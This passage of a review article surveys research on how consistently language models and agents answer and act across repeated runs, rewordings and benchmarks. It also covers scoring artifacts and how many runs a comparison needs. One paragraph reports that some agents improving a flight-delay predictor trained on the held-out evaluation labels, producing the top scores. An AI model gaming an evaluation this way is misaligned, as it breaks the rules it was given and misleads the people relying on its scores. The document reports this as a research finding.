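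The study also tested only answers given without reasoning first. The models had to write the letter of their choice immediately, and the software usually stopped them after three tokens. Pinhanez and colleagues add that larger models may have seen the test questions in training, which would make them look more consistent. They conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models, but the newest and largest models also give inconsistent answers to questions that most people find easy.

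### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 elementary prompts that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test's name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The prompts fall into 20 categories, including arithmetic, counting objects and following formatting rules. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the prompts combine text with an image and 228 are text only.

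The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variants, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as changing the wording, objects or layout while the underlying logic stays the same. Such a variant can have a different correct answer, so this is a broader test than rewording. The evaluators sampled six answers to every prompt, without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). They report the following scores:

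- pass@1 is accuracy on single attempts.
- Family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once.
- Family pass^4 is the share of families that a model solves every time. A family counts only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of its four prompts.
- The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1.

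A strict rule of this kind lowers anybody's score. Faisal reports that the human raters who checked the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. If a rater's errors fell at random, that rater would get all 16 answers right in only $0.908^{16}$, or 21%, of families. (People's errors probably cluster on certain questions, so the true figure would be higher.)

The models' errors clustered. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been scattered randomly, it would have passed about $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of families, but it passed 92.4%. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in a few families, and it was very dependable on most of the exam. Someone who knew which kinds of questions these were could send them to a person and trust the model with the rest.

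The gap between the lenient and strict scores does not measure how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt. Suppose a model always solves three variants in a family and always fails the fourth. It passes under the lenient score and fails under the strict one, yet it never gives two different verdicts on the same prompt. Another model might fail the same family under the strict score because it got one of the 16 answers wrong by chance. Repeating the question could expose this second model's error, but the first model would repeat its mistake. Separate figures for each prompt would distinguish the two cases.

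Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that further reasoning can correct a faulty calculation but can't recover a detail the model misread in the image.

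The failure rates do not describe ordinary use because the team selected questions that models sometimes get wrong. It tried candidate seeds on a panel of five models: two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered four times, and the team kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A seed that each model got wrong 1% of the time had about an 18% chance of passing this test. The team also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary reader, and Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly.

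This selection makes sense for a test meant to separate strong models, since questions that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But it means the 85.8% doesn't directly measure how often a chatbot will fail on everyday questions. The comparison between models is more useful, although the panel contained only models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company's newer models may share weaknesses with its older ones.

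### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a collection of factual statements with a missing word, each phrased in several ways. Language models of the time often filled in different answers when a statement was reworded. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method for measuring how prompt details such as punctuation and spacing affect a model's accuracy. They found that these details could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

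Recent experiments check more carefully that rewording preserves a question's meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions from two factual tests and two mathematics tests. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since those barely changed it. A language model then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that the original and the new version implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them matched, depending on the test.

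The researchers put the questions to 13 models at deterministic settings. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but the result for a question's original wording differed from the most common result among all its wordings in up to 23% of cases. Up to 47% of question sets contained at least two conflicting results. For example, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original questions and 52.7% when the researchers took the majority result across wordings, but the two results differed on 16.5% of questions.

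These rates depend on how Faghih and colleagues grouped answers. On the factual tests, they labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, though it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Changes to or from a correct answer could account for at most 15.9% of questions, and only if no question was right both times. On at least 5.9%, the model moved between giving a wrong answer and giving none. The study also records no change when a model names one wrong city and then another, because both answers count as incorrect.

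A small part of the instability may not come from wording, because models can give different outputs for identical prompts even under deterministic settings. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders with 880 items and two wordings of the instructions, lists this noise as an obstacle to measuring sensitivity to wording.

Other experiments also find that average accuracy stays steady while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of diseased tissue. Rewording had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of answers changed. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when the experimenters varied only the sentence that introduced the task. Such changes matter in a hospital even if average accuracy holds, because correcting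 one patient's diagnosis doesn't help another whose diagnosis has become wrong.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined how often models put a particular subject first when making a decision. It compared 262 prompts with reworded versions, sampling four answers to each, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models' overall choices. This is some evidence that rewording doesn't change models' general tendencies, though it may still change their answers to individual prompts.

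Rewording sometimes lowers average accuracy, possibly because models are familiar with the published questions. Faghih and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points when the wording of MMLU questions changed. The paper attributes much of this fall to models having seen the original questions in training, and it found signs of such contamination in 13.8% of the questions.

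The explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm from accuracy alone, because a rewritten question may also be harder to read or may lose a detail from the original. The paper's figures fit it only loosely. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points in each, while science and technology subjects as a group had the most contamination. Whatever the cause, a benchmark score based on one well-known wording may overestimate how well a model answers questions that users phrase themselves.

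### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have mistaken faults in their scoring for faults in the models. Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counting the most probable one as its choice, without letting the model write out an answer. Others search the model's reply for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer". These methods may mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

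To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. The questions stayed the same across versions, but some versions replaced lettered options with numbered ones, for example. The researchers scored the results by the usual methods and also had another language model judge whether each written reply meant the same as the reference answer.

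Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a percentage point when a language model judged the answers. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became steadier with a language model as judge. The average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

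Scoring can be fair without a language model as the judge. On a mathematics test, the usual scoring software, which recognises equivalent expressions, gave results about as stable as the judge's. Scoring can also distort comparisons between languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each multiple-choice option by the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of by the benchmark's single phrasing. This narrowed score gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one family of tests and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on another.

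Hua and colleagues make a convincing case about averages and rankings, but their evidence on individual questions is weaker. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that correctness was the same under all 12 versions for 73% of questions. The other 27% were answered correctly under some versions and incorrectly under others. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correctness stayed the same for only 52%. The researchers present these figures as proof that instructions have minimal impact, but someone who relies on a single answer may well disagree.

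Agreement across 12 versions is a demanding standard. If each reply had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual result, only about 73% of questions would show no change. However, some of the agreement was repeated failure to answer correctly. Correctness was unchanged on 88% of the SimpleQA questions, the highest share of any benchmark, but GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in that check, answered only 15.7% of Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA questions correctly.

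Better scoring therefore removes most of the apparent swings in average accuracy, including some of the largest, but answers to individual questions still change. Faghih and colleagues let models answer freely and treated equivalent numbers as the same, and they still found many conflicts.

### Why the substance changes

A model's probabilities depend on the exact text of the prompt, so rewording a question can change them even when its meaning stays the same. Training teaches a model to treat many phrasings alike, but nothing forces the probabilities to be exactly equal.

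Suppose a rewording lowers the first answer's score by 0.4 relative to the second, at temperature 1. By the formula for two options in the previous section, a question with a 55/45 split between the answers shifts to 45/55, while one with a 99/1 split shifts to about 98.5/1.5. If the decoder always picks the more likely answer, the rewording changes its answer only on the question that started at 55/45.

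When the decoder samples, the same rewording is much harder to detect. On the evenly divided question, two runs disagree 49.5% of the time with the same wording and 50.5% of the time with different wordings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) provides a little direct evidence that answers to close questions are more likely to change. Two models compared pairs of responses 20 times under each of two sets of instructions. The preferred response stayed the same on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. Verdicts were generally less consistent under the second set of instructions, particularly on questions that had been borderline under the first. The test used only ten questions, and the second set also asked the models to work step by step, which may itself change verdicts.

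Close splits can arise because the training text contains competing answers. Many reference books give the Nile as the world's longest river, while some measurements favour the Amazon. A model trained on both kinds of text may assign probability to both rivers. A question phrased like a school quiz might resemble texts that name the Nile, while one phrased like a geography paper might resemble texts that discuss the dispute. The same can happen with a common misconception and its correction, though only one of those answers is right.

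In other cases the question leaves out something the answer depends on. "How many countries are there?" has at least two defensible answers, 193 if only members of the United Nations count and 195 if its two observer states do too. A model that says 193 on one run and 195 on the next may have the facts right both times and be filling in the missing definition differently. Forcing it to choose one number would make it consistent but no more helpful. A better reply gives both numbers with their definitions, or asks which definition the user wants.

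Lack of knowledge also spreads probability among several answers. A model that has rarely encountered a person's birth year may assign similar probabilities to several years, and small changes then determine which one it states. The visual questions in Humanity's First Exam are similar. In one, the number of mugs without steam is unambiguous, but a model that perceives the picture poorly can still assign similar probabilities to three and four.

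These causes need different remedies. A user can fix an underspecified question by adding the missing definition, while a model that lacks a fact needs access to a source that contains it. Someone has to read the conflicting answers to choose the right remedy, because a 55/45 split produces the same flip rate whatever its cause.

### From one question to an agent

Kelly and colleagues restricted their exam to single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. This makes the scores easier to interpret but harder to apply to agents. Rojas suggests that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. With 97% accuracy at each step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half after 23 steps.

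That calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step has to be right and that the agent never recovers. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were far from independent. An agent may also notice a mistake when a tool returns an error message or an expected file is missing. But it may instead store an early mistake in its notes and rely on it for the rest of the run, so that one wrong answer does more damage than the formula predicts. A test of separate questions can't show which of these is more common.

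A benchmark that compares answers also can't show which changes affect an agent's decisions. If an agent estimates a repair bill at $400 on one run and $450 on another, a rule that approves anything under $500 approves both. Estimates of $495 and $505 are closer together but lead to opposite decisions. The benchmark would count both pairs as conflicts, or neither if it allowed differences of up to $50.

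In single-question experiments, a researcher writes each prompt in advance. In an agent, much of the next prompt comes from the model's earlier output and from tool results. A harmless difference in how one step summarises a document can therefore reword the next step's question, even though nobody changed the instructions. Single-question tests also don't cover cases where a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects, since that takes at least one more turn of conversation.

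## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Running a whole agent several times on the same task shows the net effect of the mistakes it makes and the ones it corrects. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, developed at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks with the customer, uses tools that read and edit a database, and must follow a written policy. The agent passes if the database ends in the state the task specifies, whatever steps it took.

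Yao and colleagues also proposed pass^k as a measure of an agent's reliability. Sierra reports that early agents, based on models such as GPT-4, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If every task had a 50% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time, so the agents must have been very dependable on a sizeable minority of tasks.

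The simulated customer's replies vary between runs, so some of the variation comes from the customer and not the agent. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues also found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A wrong answer key can make a competent agent fail on every run and appear incapable but perfectly consistent.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

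Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They added 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer the setting. Their measure of outcome consistency is

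$$C = \frac{(2s_1-1)^2 + (2s_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2s_N-1)^2}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $s_i$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $i$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on four runs out of five, the score is $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36 because the formula measures how often its runs agree. Two such runs have the same result 68% of the time. The formula rescales agreement so that 50%, the rate at which two coin tosses match, becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, so 68% becomes 0.36.

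With only a few runs per task, the measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. For a true success rate $p$ and $K$ runs, its expected value is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$. An agent with an 80% chance of success would score 0.49 on average over five runs, and one that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. The low scores that Rabanser and colleagues found are therefore not a result of having too few runs. (Readers found a mistake in the formula as an earlier preprint stated it. The version above is from the paper published at the ICML conference in 2026.)

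Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both tests. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into an overall reliability score. That score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA over the 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they allow fewer kinds of action.

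The agents chose similar actions on each run but often took them in a different order. Suppose an agent searches, reads a page, searches again and does a calculation in one run, but in another does both searches before reading the page and calculating. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on the measure that compares mixes. The measure for order counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. These four-action sequences differ by two edits, so the runs score 0.5.

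Rabanser and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in planning, but some gap is expected because runs with the same mix can have different orders. Runs with the same order must have the same mix, so the mix score can never be lower than the order score on these two measures, and only the size of the gap is informative. A different order may also be harmless. An agent learns the same things whether it looks up a customer's address or purchase history first.

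Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than making the tools fail did. When the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, for example by timing out, most models recovered and lost little accuracy. Most recent models also handled reworded airline requests well, but several lost a lot of accuracy on reworded GAIA questions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to entirely different websites.

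Some of that loss may come from the rewordings themselves. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The only automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed versions shorter than ten characters. Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, checked that each rewording asked for the same information. GAIA requires an answer that matches the reference almost exactly, so a rewording that dropped a detail about the required format could make a good agent fail.

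### Tools, their order and their arguments

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at what agents put into their tool calls as well as which tools they chose. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models or the servers running them.

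Yagubyan used the same edit-counting measure as Rabanser and colleagues to compare the order of tools, and the average score was 0.87. The average was 0.69 for arguments, which are the details an agent supplies with each call. The argument score is the number of details two calls share divided by the number of distinct details across both. For example, two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

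This strict measure counts "Alice" and "alice" as different, even if the tool treats them as the same person. It also gives zero to any step where the two runs called different tools, so a change of tool lowers both scores. The 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that agents changed 31% of their decisions.

Rabanser and colleagues found the order of actions less stable than the mix of actions, while Yagubyan found order more stable than the arguments. Both findings can be true of the same agent because they compare order with different things. The office tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, which leaves little room for reordering.

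Agents were less consistent when requests were ambiguous. Four tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Their average argument score was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the clearer tasks, and their tool-order score was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than changing the model does, but compares two different statistics to reach this conclusion. On a common scale, ambiguity accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in arguments and the choice of model for 8%. For tool order, ambiguity accounts for about 5% and the choice of model for 15%. Clearer instructions probably help, but four vague tasks are too few to show that they help more than a better model.

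When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore recommends monitoring only the first two tool calls, but the 60% figure is high partly because the tasks were short. If the first difference were equally likely to come at any step of a three-step task, it would come in the first two steps 67% of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that much longer runs differed early on. They asked coding agents to fix real software bugs and compared the text of repeated runs. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token after the prompt at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs by another model at temperature 0, the text matched for 93 tokens, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first, the agent searched a single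 file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The example shows how runs can separate, but it doesn't prove that the choice between "search" and "check" decided the outcome, since something later in the runs could have caused the different results. The first difference also comes early in any long text, whether or not it matters. If each token had a 1% chance of differing, half of all first differences would fall within the first 69 tokens. To find out which differences matter, a researcher has to change one step and nothing else.

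### Consistency and correctness

Yagubyan also scored each run for correctness. When a model's tool order was stable on a task (0.90 or higher), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less stable. Mehta and colleagues found a similar link in agents that search for answers to questions. Neither result shows that a more consistent agent would be more correct.

Task difficulty can make consistency and correctness rise and fall together, even if neither influences the other. A simple request to schedule one meeting has an obvious sequence of tool calls, so agents tend to choose it every time and get the task right. A complicated request has more plausible sequences and more ways to fail.

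Part of the link between tool order and correctness also comes from the scoring method. A run counts as correct only if the agent calls every required tool, so skipping one makes the run fail and also lowers the tool-order score. Even so, the correlation was only 0.32, so each measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other.

Forcing an agent to be consistent can also make it repeat a mistake on every run, as deterministic decoding can with the login alert. If a developer sets a fixed sequence of tools that books meetings without checking the calendar, the agent will ignore conflicts every time.

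People often set the temperature to zero to get more repeatable behaviour. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature and keeping the rest of the agent the same, and found that the effect on accuracy depends on the model. For DeepSWE-preview in one agent program, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the overall score still varied just as much between repetitions. For Devstral-2, lowering it from 0.2 to zero made no detectable difference.

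Yagubyan found no significant link between stable arguments and correctness, and calls variation in arguments benign. That is reasonable for the office tasks, where it was mostly the wording of emails and searches that varied, but it wouldn't hold for a refund, where the amount is an argument. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

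### Model size, model age and type of task

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the *Key Findings* page of the project's website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring could also explain the result, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, and loses it if it improves enough to succeed half the time.

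*Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to discover the laws of simulated worlds, gives an example. The two leading agents solved about half of the worlds they repeated, and their results had an average variance of 0.125 across three attempts. For two cheaper agents, it was 0.054. The leading agents looked less consistent largely because they sometimes succeeded. (The comparison is rough because the cheaper agents repeated all 80 worlds and the leading ones only a sample.)

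*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3, the share of tasks an agent passes three times in a row, by the agent's average success rate. An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs and has a pass^3 of 45% therefore scores 0.75. An agent that nearly always fails can't get a high score unless its few successes are repeatable.

Even apart from this problem, the evidence on how model size affects consistency is mixed. In the multiple-choice tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, larger models were more consistent. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had almost identical tool-order scores, 0.91 and 0.92. Anyone considering a small model for its consistency should also check how often it is right.

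The newest models can be far more consistent than the ones Rabanser and colleagues tested. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. The model fully completed 42 tasks on every run, two tasks on four runs and six tasks on none. These results score 0.97 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency.

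The steps still varied. The agent succeeded every time at tidying a column of film titles, but it took between two and seven rounds of actions. In the longest run, it entered a formula row by row and took 97 seconds. In the shortest, it filled the whole column at once and took 40 seconds. The difference affected only time and cost.

On other tasks, the same model is much less dependable. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 29 software tasks involving games. It solved 18 tasks at least once but only 10 every time. Results on Li and colleagues' business tasks fall in between. The table also includes Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench* (2026), where agents have to make exact changes to the data in simulated products, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the planning and optimisation problems of *ORAgentBench* (2026).

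| Model and tasks | Runs per task | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks | 20 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, game software | 3 | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Kimi-K3, product data | 3 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, planning and optimisation | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |

An agent's results are more likely to vary over more runs, so fewer of the business tasks would have had mixed results if Li and colleagues had run each one only three times. The desktop tasks were also short, at about six rounds of actions each, and Aggarwal and colleagues chose a small set of them to represent a larger benchmark. Even with these differences, GPT-6 Astra's results show that consistency depends on both the model and the type of task.

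Task difficulty affects whether an agent succeeds on every run more than it affects how often its results vary. In *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34% of the easy tasks and 29% of the hard ones in some runs but not others. Among tasks it solved at least once, it solved 7 of the 18 easy ones on every run, but only 1 of the 11 hard ones.

Results on research tasks vary in a similar way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares four runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Improvements from standard engineering, such as using a stronger base model, appeared in every run. Improvements that depended on a new idea varied more between runs. The paper therefore recommends using such runs to look for the best idea rather than to rank agents.

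### How much benchmark scores vary

An agent's average score over many tasks varies much less between runs than its results on individual tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. They repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each combination of agent and temperature, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst benchmark scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a typical standard deviation was 1.5 points.

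That sounds small, but it implies many changed results. If tasks vary independently, the variance of the benchmark score is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks, divided by the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 0.015 on 500 tasks means that the average of $p(1-p)$ is

$$0.015^2 \times 500 \approx 0.11.$$

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, two runs on that task disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. By this formula, two repetitions of the benchmark would give different results on about 22% of tasks, or more than 100 of the 500. Most of these differences cancel out in the average score. The agents' pass@k and pass^k scores also show inconsistency between runs. DeepSWE-preview in one agent program solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37.4%.

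Small differences between agents' scores can easily be noise. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build and update web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within 0.001 of each other, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. Claude Fable 5's score varied by only 0.004. These estimates of variation are rough because they come from three runs per model.

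Scores on a single task can vary far more. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes an agent that ranked 19 formulations of an underwater glue in five separate runs. Every run finished normally, but the scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.975. Across 29 tasks, the repeated runs confirmed which agent was best and which were in the upper and lower groups, but couldn't determine the order within each group.

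Grading also adds variation. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, graded the same finished programs more than once. Regrading alone changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points. Scores from separate runs had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points, so the agents accounted for most of the variation. Seven programs passed one grading and failed another because their numerical errors were close to the permitted limit.

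Language models used as graders can add about as much variation as the agents they grade. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), repeating both the agent runs and the grading gave standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points for two models, while regrading the same records gave 0.79 and 0.95 points. The settings differed slightly and each figure comes from only three repetitions, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the agents' share. If a benchmark never regrades the same run, its users may mistake the grader's inconsistency for the agent's.

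### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart depends on how much their scores vary and how small a difference matters. A common approximation for the number of runs of each agent is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference in average score. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at the same figures. Each of their runs covers the whole benchmark, so 9 runs means 4,500 attempts at tasks.

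Agents are commonly run too few times to detect small differences reliably. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work on a computer's command line, requires at least five attempts per task. If its scores vary as much as those on SWE-bench Verified, five attempts are enough to reliably detect differences of about 2.7 points or more.

A company choosing an agent for one job may need even more runs, because it has no large set of tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with 584 runs on a single task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the program's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks late flights above punctual ones, on a million flights that the agents never saw.

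In the main experiment, researchers ran three agent programs with each of two open-weight models, 52 times per combination. The averages of the best and worst combinations differed by 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination, 0.0107. With three runs each, the weaker of two agent programs using the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula above, telling the best and worst agent programs apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

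Ten of the 312 runs produced programs that used data in forbidden ways, such as training on the labelled file meant only for evaluation. These ten programs included the seven with the highest scores, so someone who ran an agent many times and kept the highest-scoring program would probably have chosen one that broke the rules.

Once the researchers removed such programs, though, a few attempts were enough to get a better result. Keeping the best of three raised the typical score from 0.7412 to 0.7493. The original program scored 0.7148, so this increased the improvement by about 30%. Three runs can find a good program but can't identify a better agent, because testing a finished program on many flights measures its quality precisely, while an agent's average quality has to be estimated from runs that vary widely. On flights from the following year, however, the programs kept only a third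 of their improvement.

A few runs are enough to rank agents whose scores differ widely. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write fast physics simulations. Over three runs, the agent based on Claude Opus scored 64% to 66% on the main measure, and the one based on GPT scored 38% to 42%. More runs would be very unlikely to reverse that order.

More repetitions also don't make up for having too few tasks. Suppose an evaluator tests $N$ tasks $K$ times each. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks' success rates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs on one task, the variance of the estimated average is

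$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}.$$

With a fixed budget of $NK$ runs, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $N$ grows, so running as many tasks as possible once each gives the best estimate of average performance. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rewritten versions of coding tasks. But one run per task can't show whether the agent would succeed again. An evaluator needs at least eight runs of a task to estimate its pass^8 without assuming anything about how the runs vary.

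## Experiments that change one step and measure the next decision

Repeating an agent's run shows how often its results differ, but not which step made them differ. Reading the transcripts often can't show this either. If an agent misreads a web page and later gives a wrong answer, the misreading may have caused the wrong answer, or a confusing task may have caused both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should test such explanations by stopping the agent partway through a task, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue. As in tests of rewording, researchers also need continuations without the change for comparison.

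Restoring an agent to an earlier point may not reproduce what happened next in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a fixed program in place of the language model. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 restored states behaved differently from the original, although the saved data matched exactly. The saved data left out the position in the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference. Comparing only copies of the same state, or only final grades, would have missed the problem, because the copies always behaved the same way and the grades never changed.

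### How a difference reaches the next decision

A difference in one step can change the evidence available to the next step, the action the agent takes, and the history given to all later steps.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tested how deleting one document from what a search agent had read changed the rest of its run. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. After each deletion, the researchers replayed the rest of the run and compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches with those of the original run.

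One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The agent's first search found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but did not mention her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the party. The first passage was not enough to answer the question by itself, but the agent needed it to know whose party to look up.

The median deletion changed none of the three measures. However, about 36% of the documents, like the Lingle passage, did not help a model that read them in isolation, yet removing them made the run worse on balance. The estimate fell to 27% when the researchers used search-engine scores to judge a document's usefulness in isolation. A run could also count as worse only because the agent needed one more search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute every change to the missing document, but numerical differences may have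 caused some changes, even at a temperature of zero.

Experiments on medical reasoning also suggest that a minority of steps have most of the influence. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) classifies 15.3% of steps as key drivers of quality and 18.5% as harmful. Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with reasoning from another question, lowered the paper's measure of overall quality by 27% to 51%.

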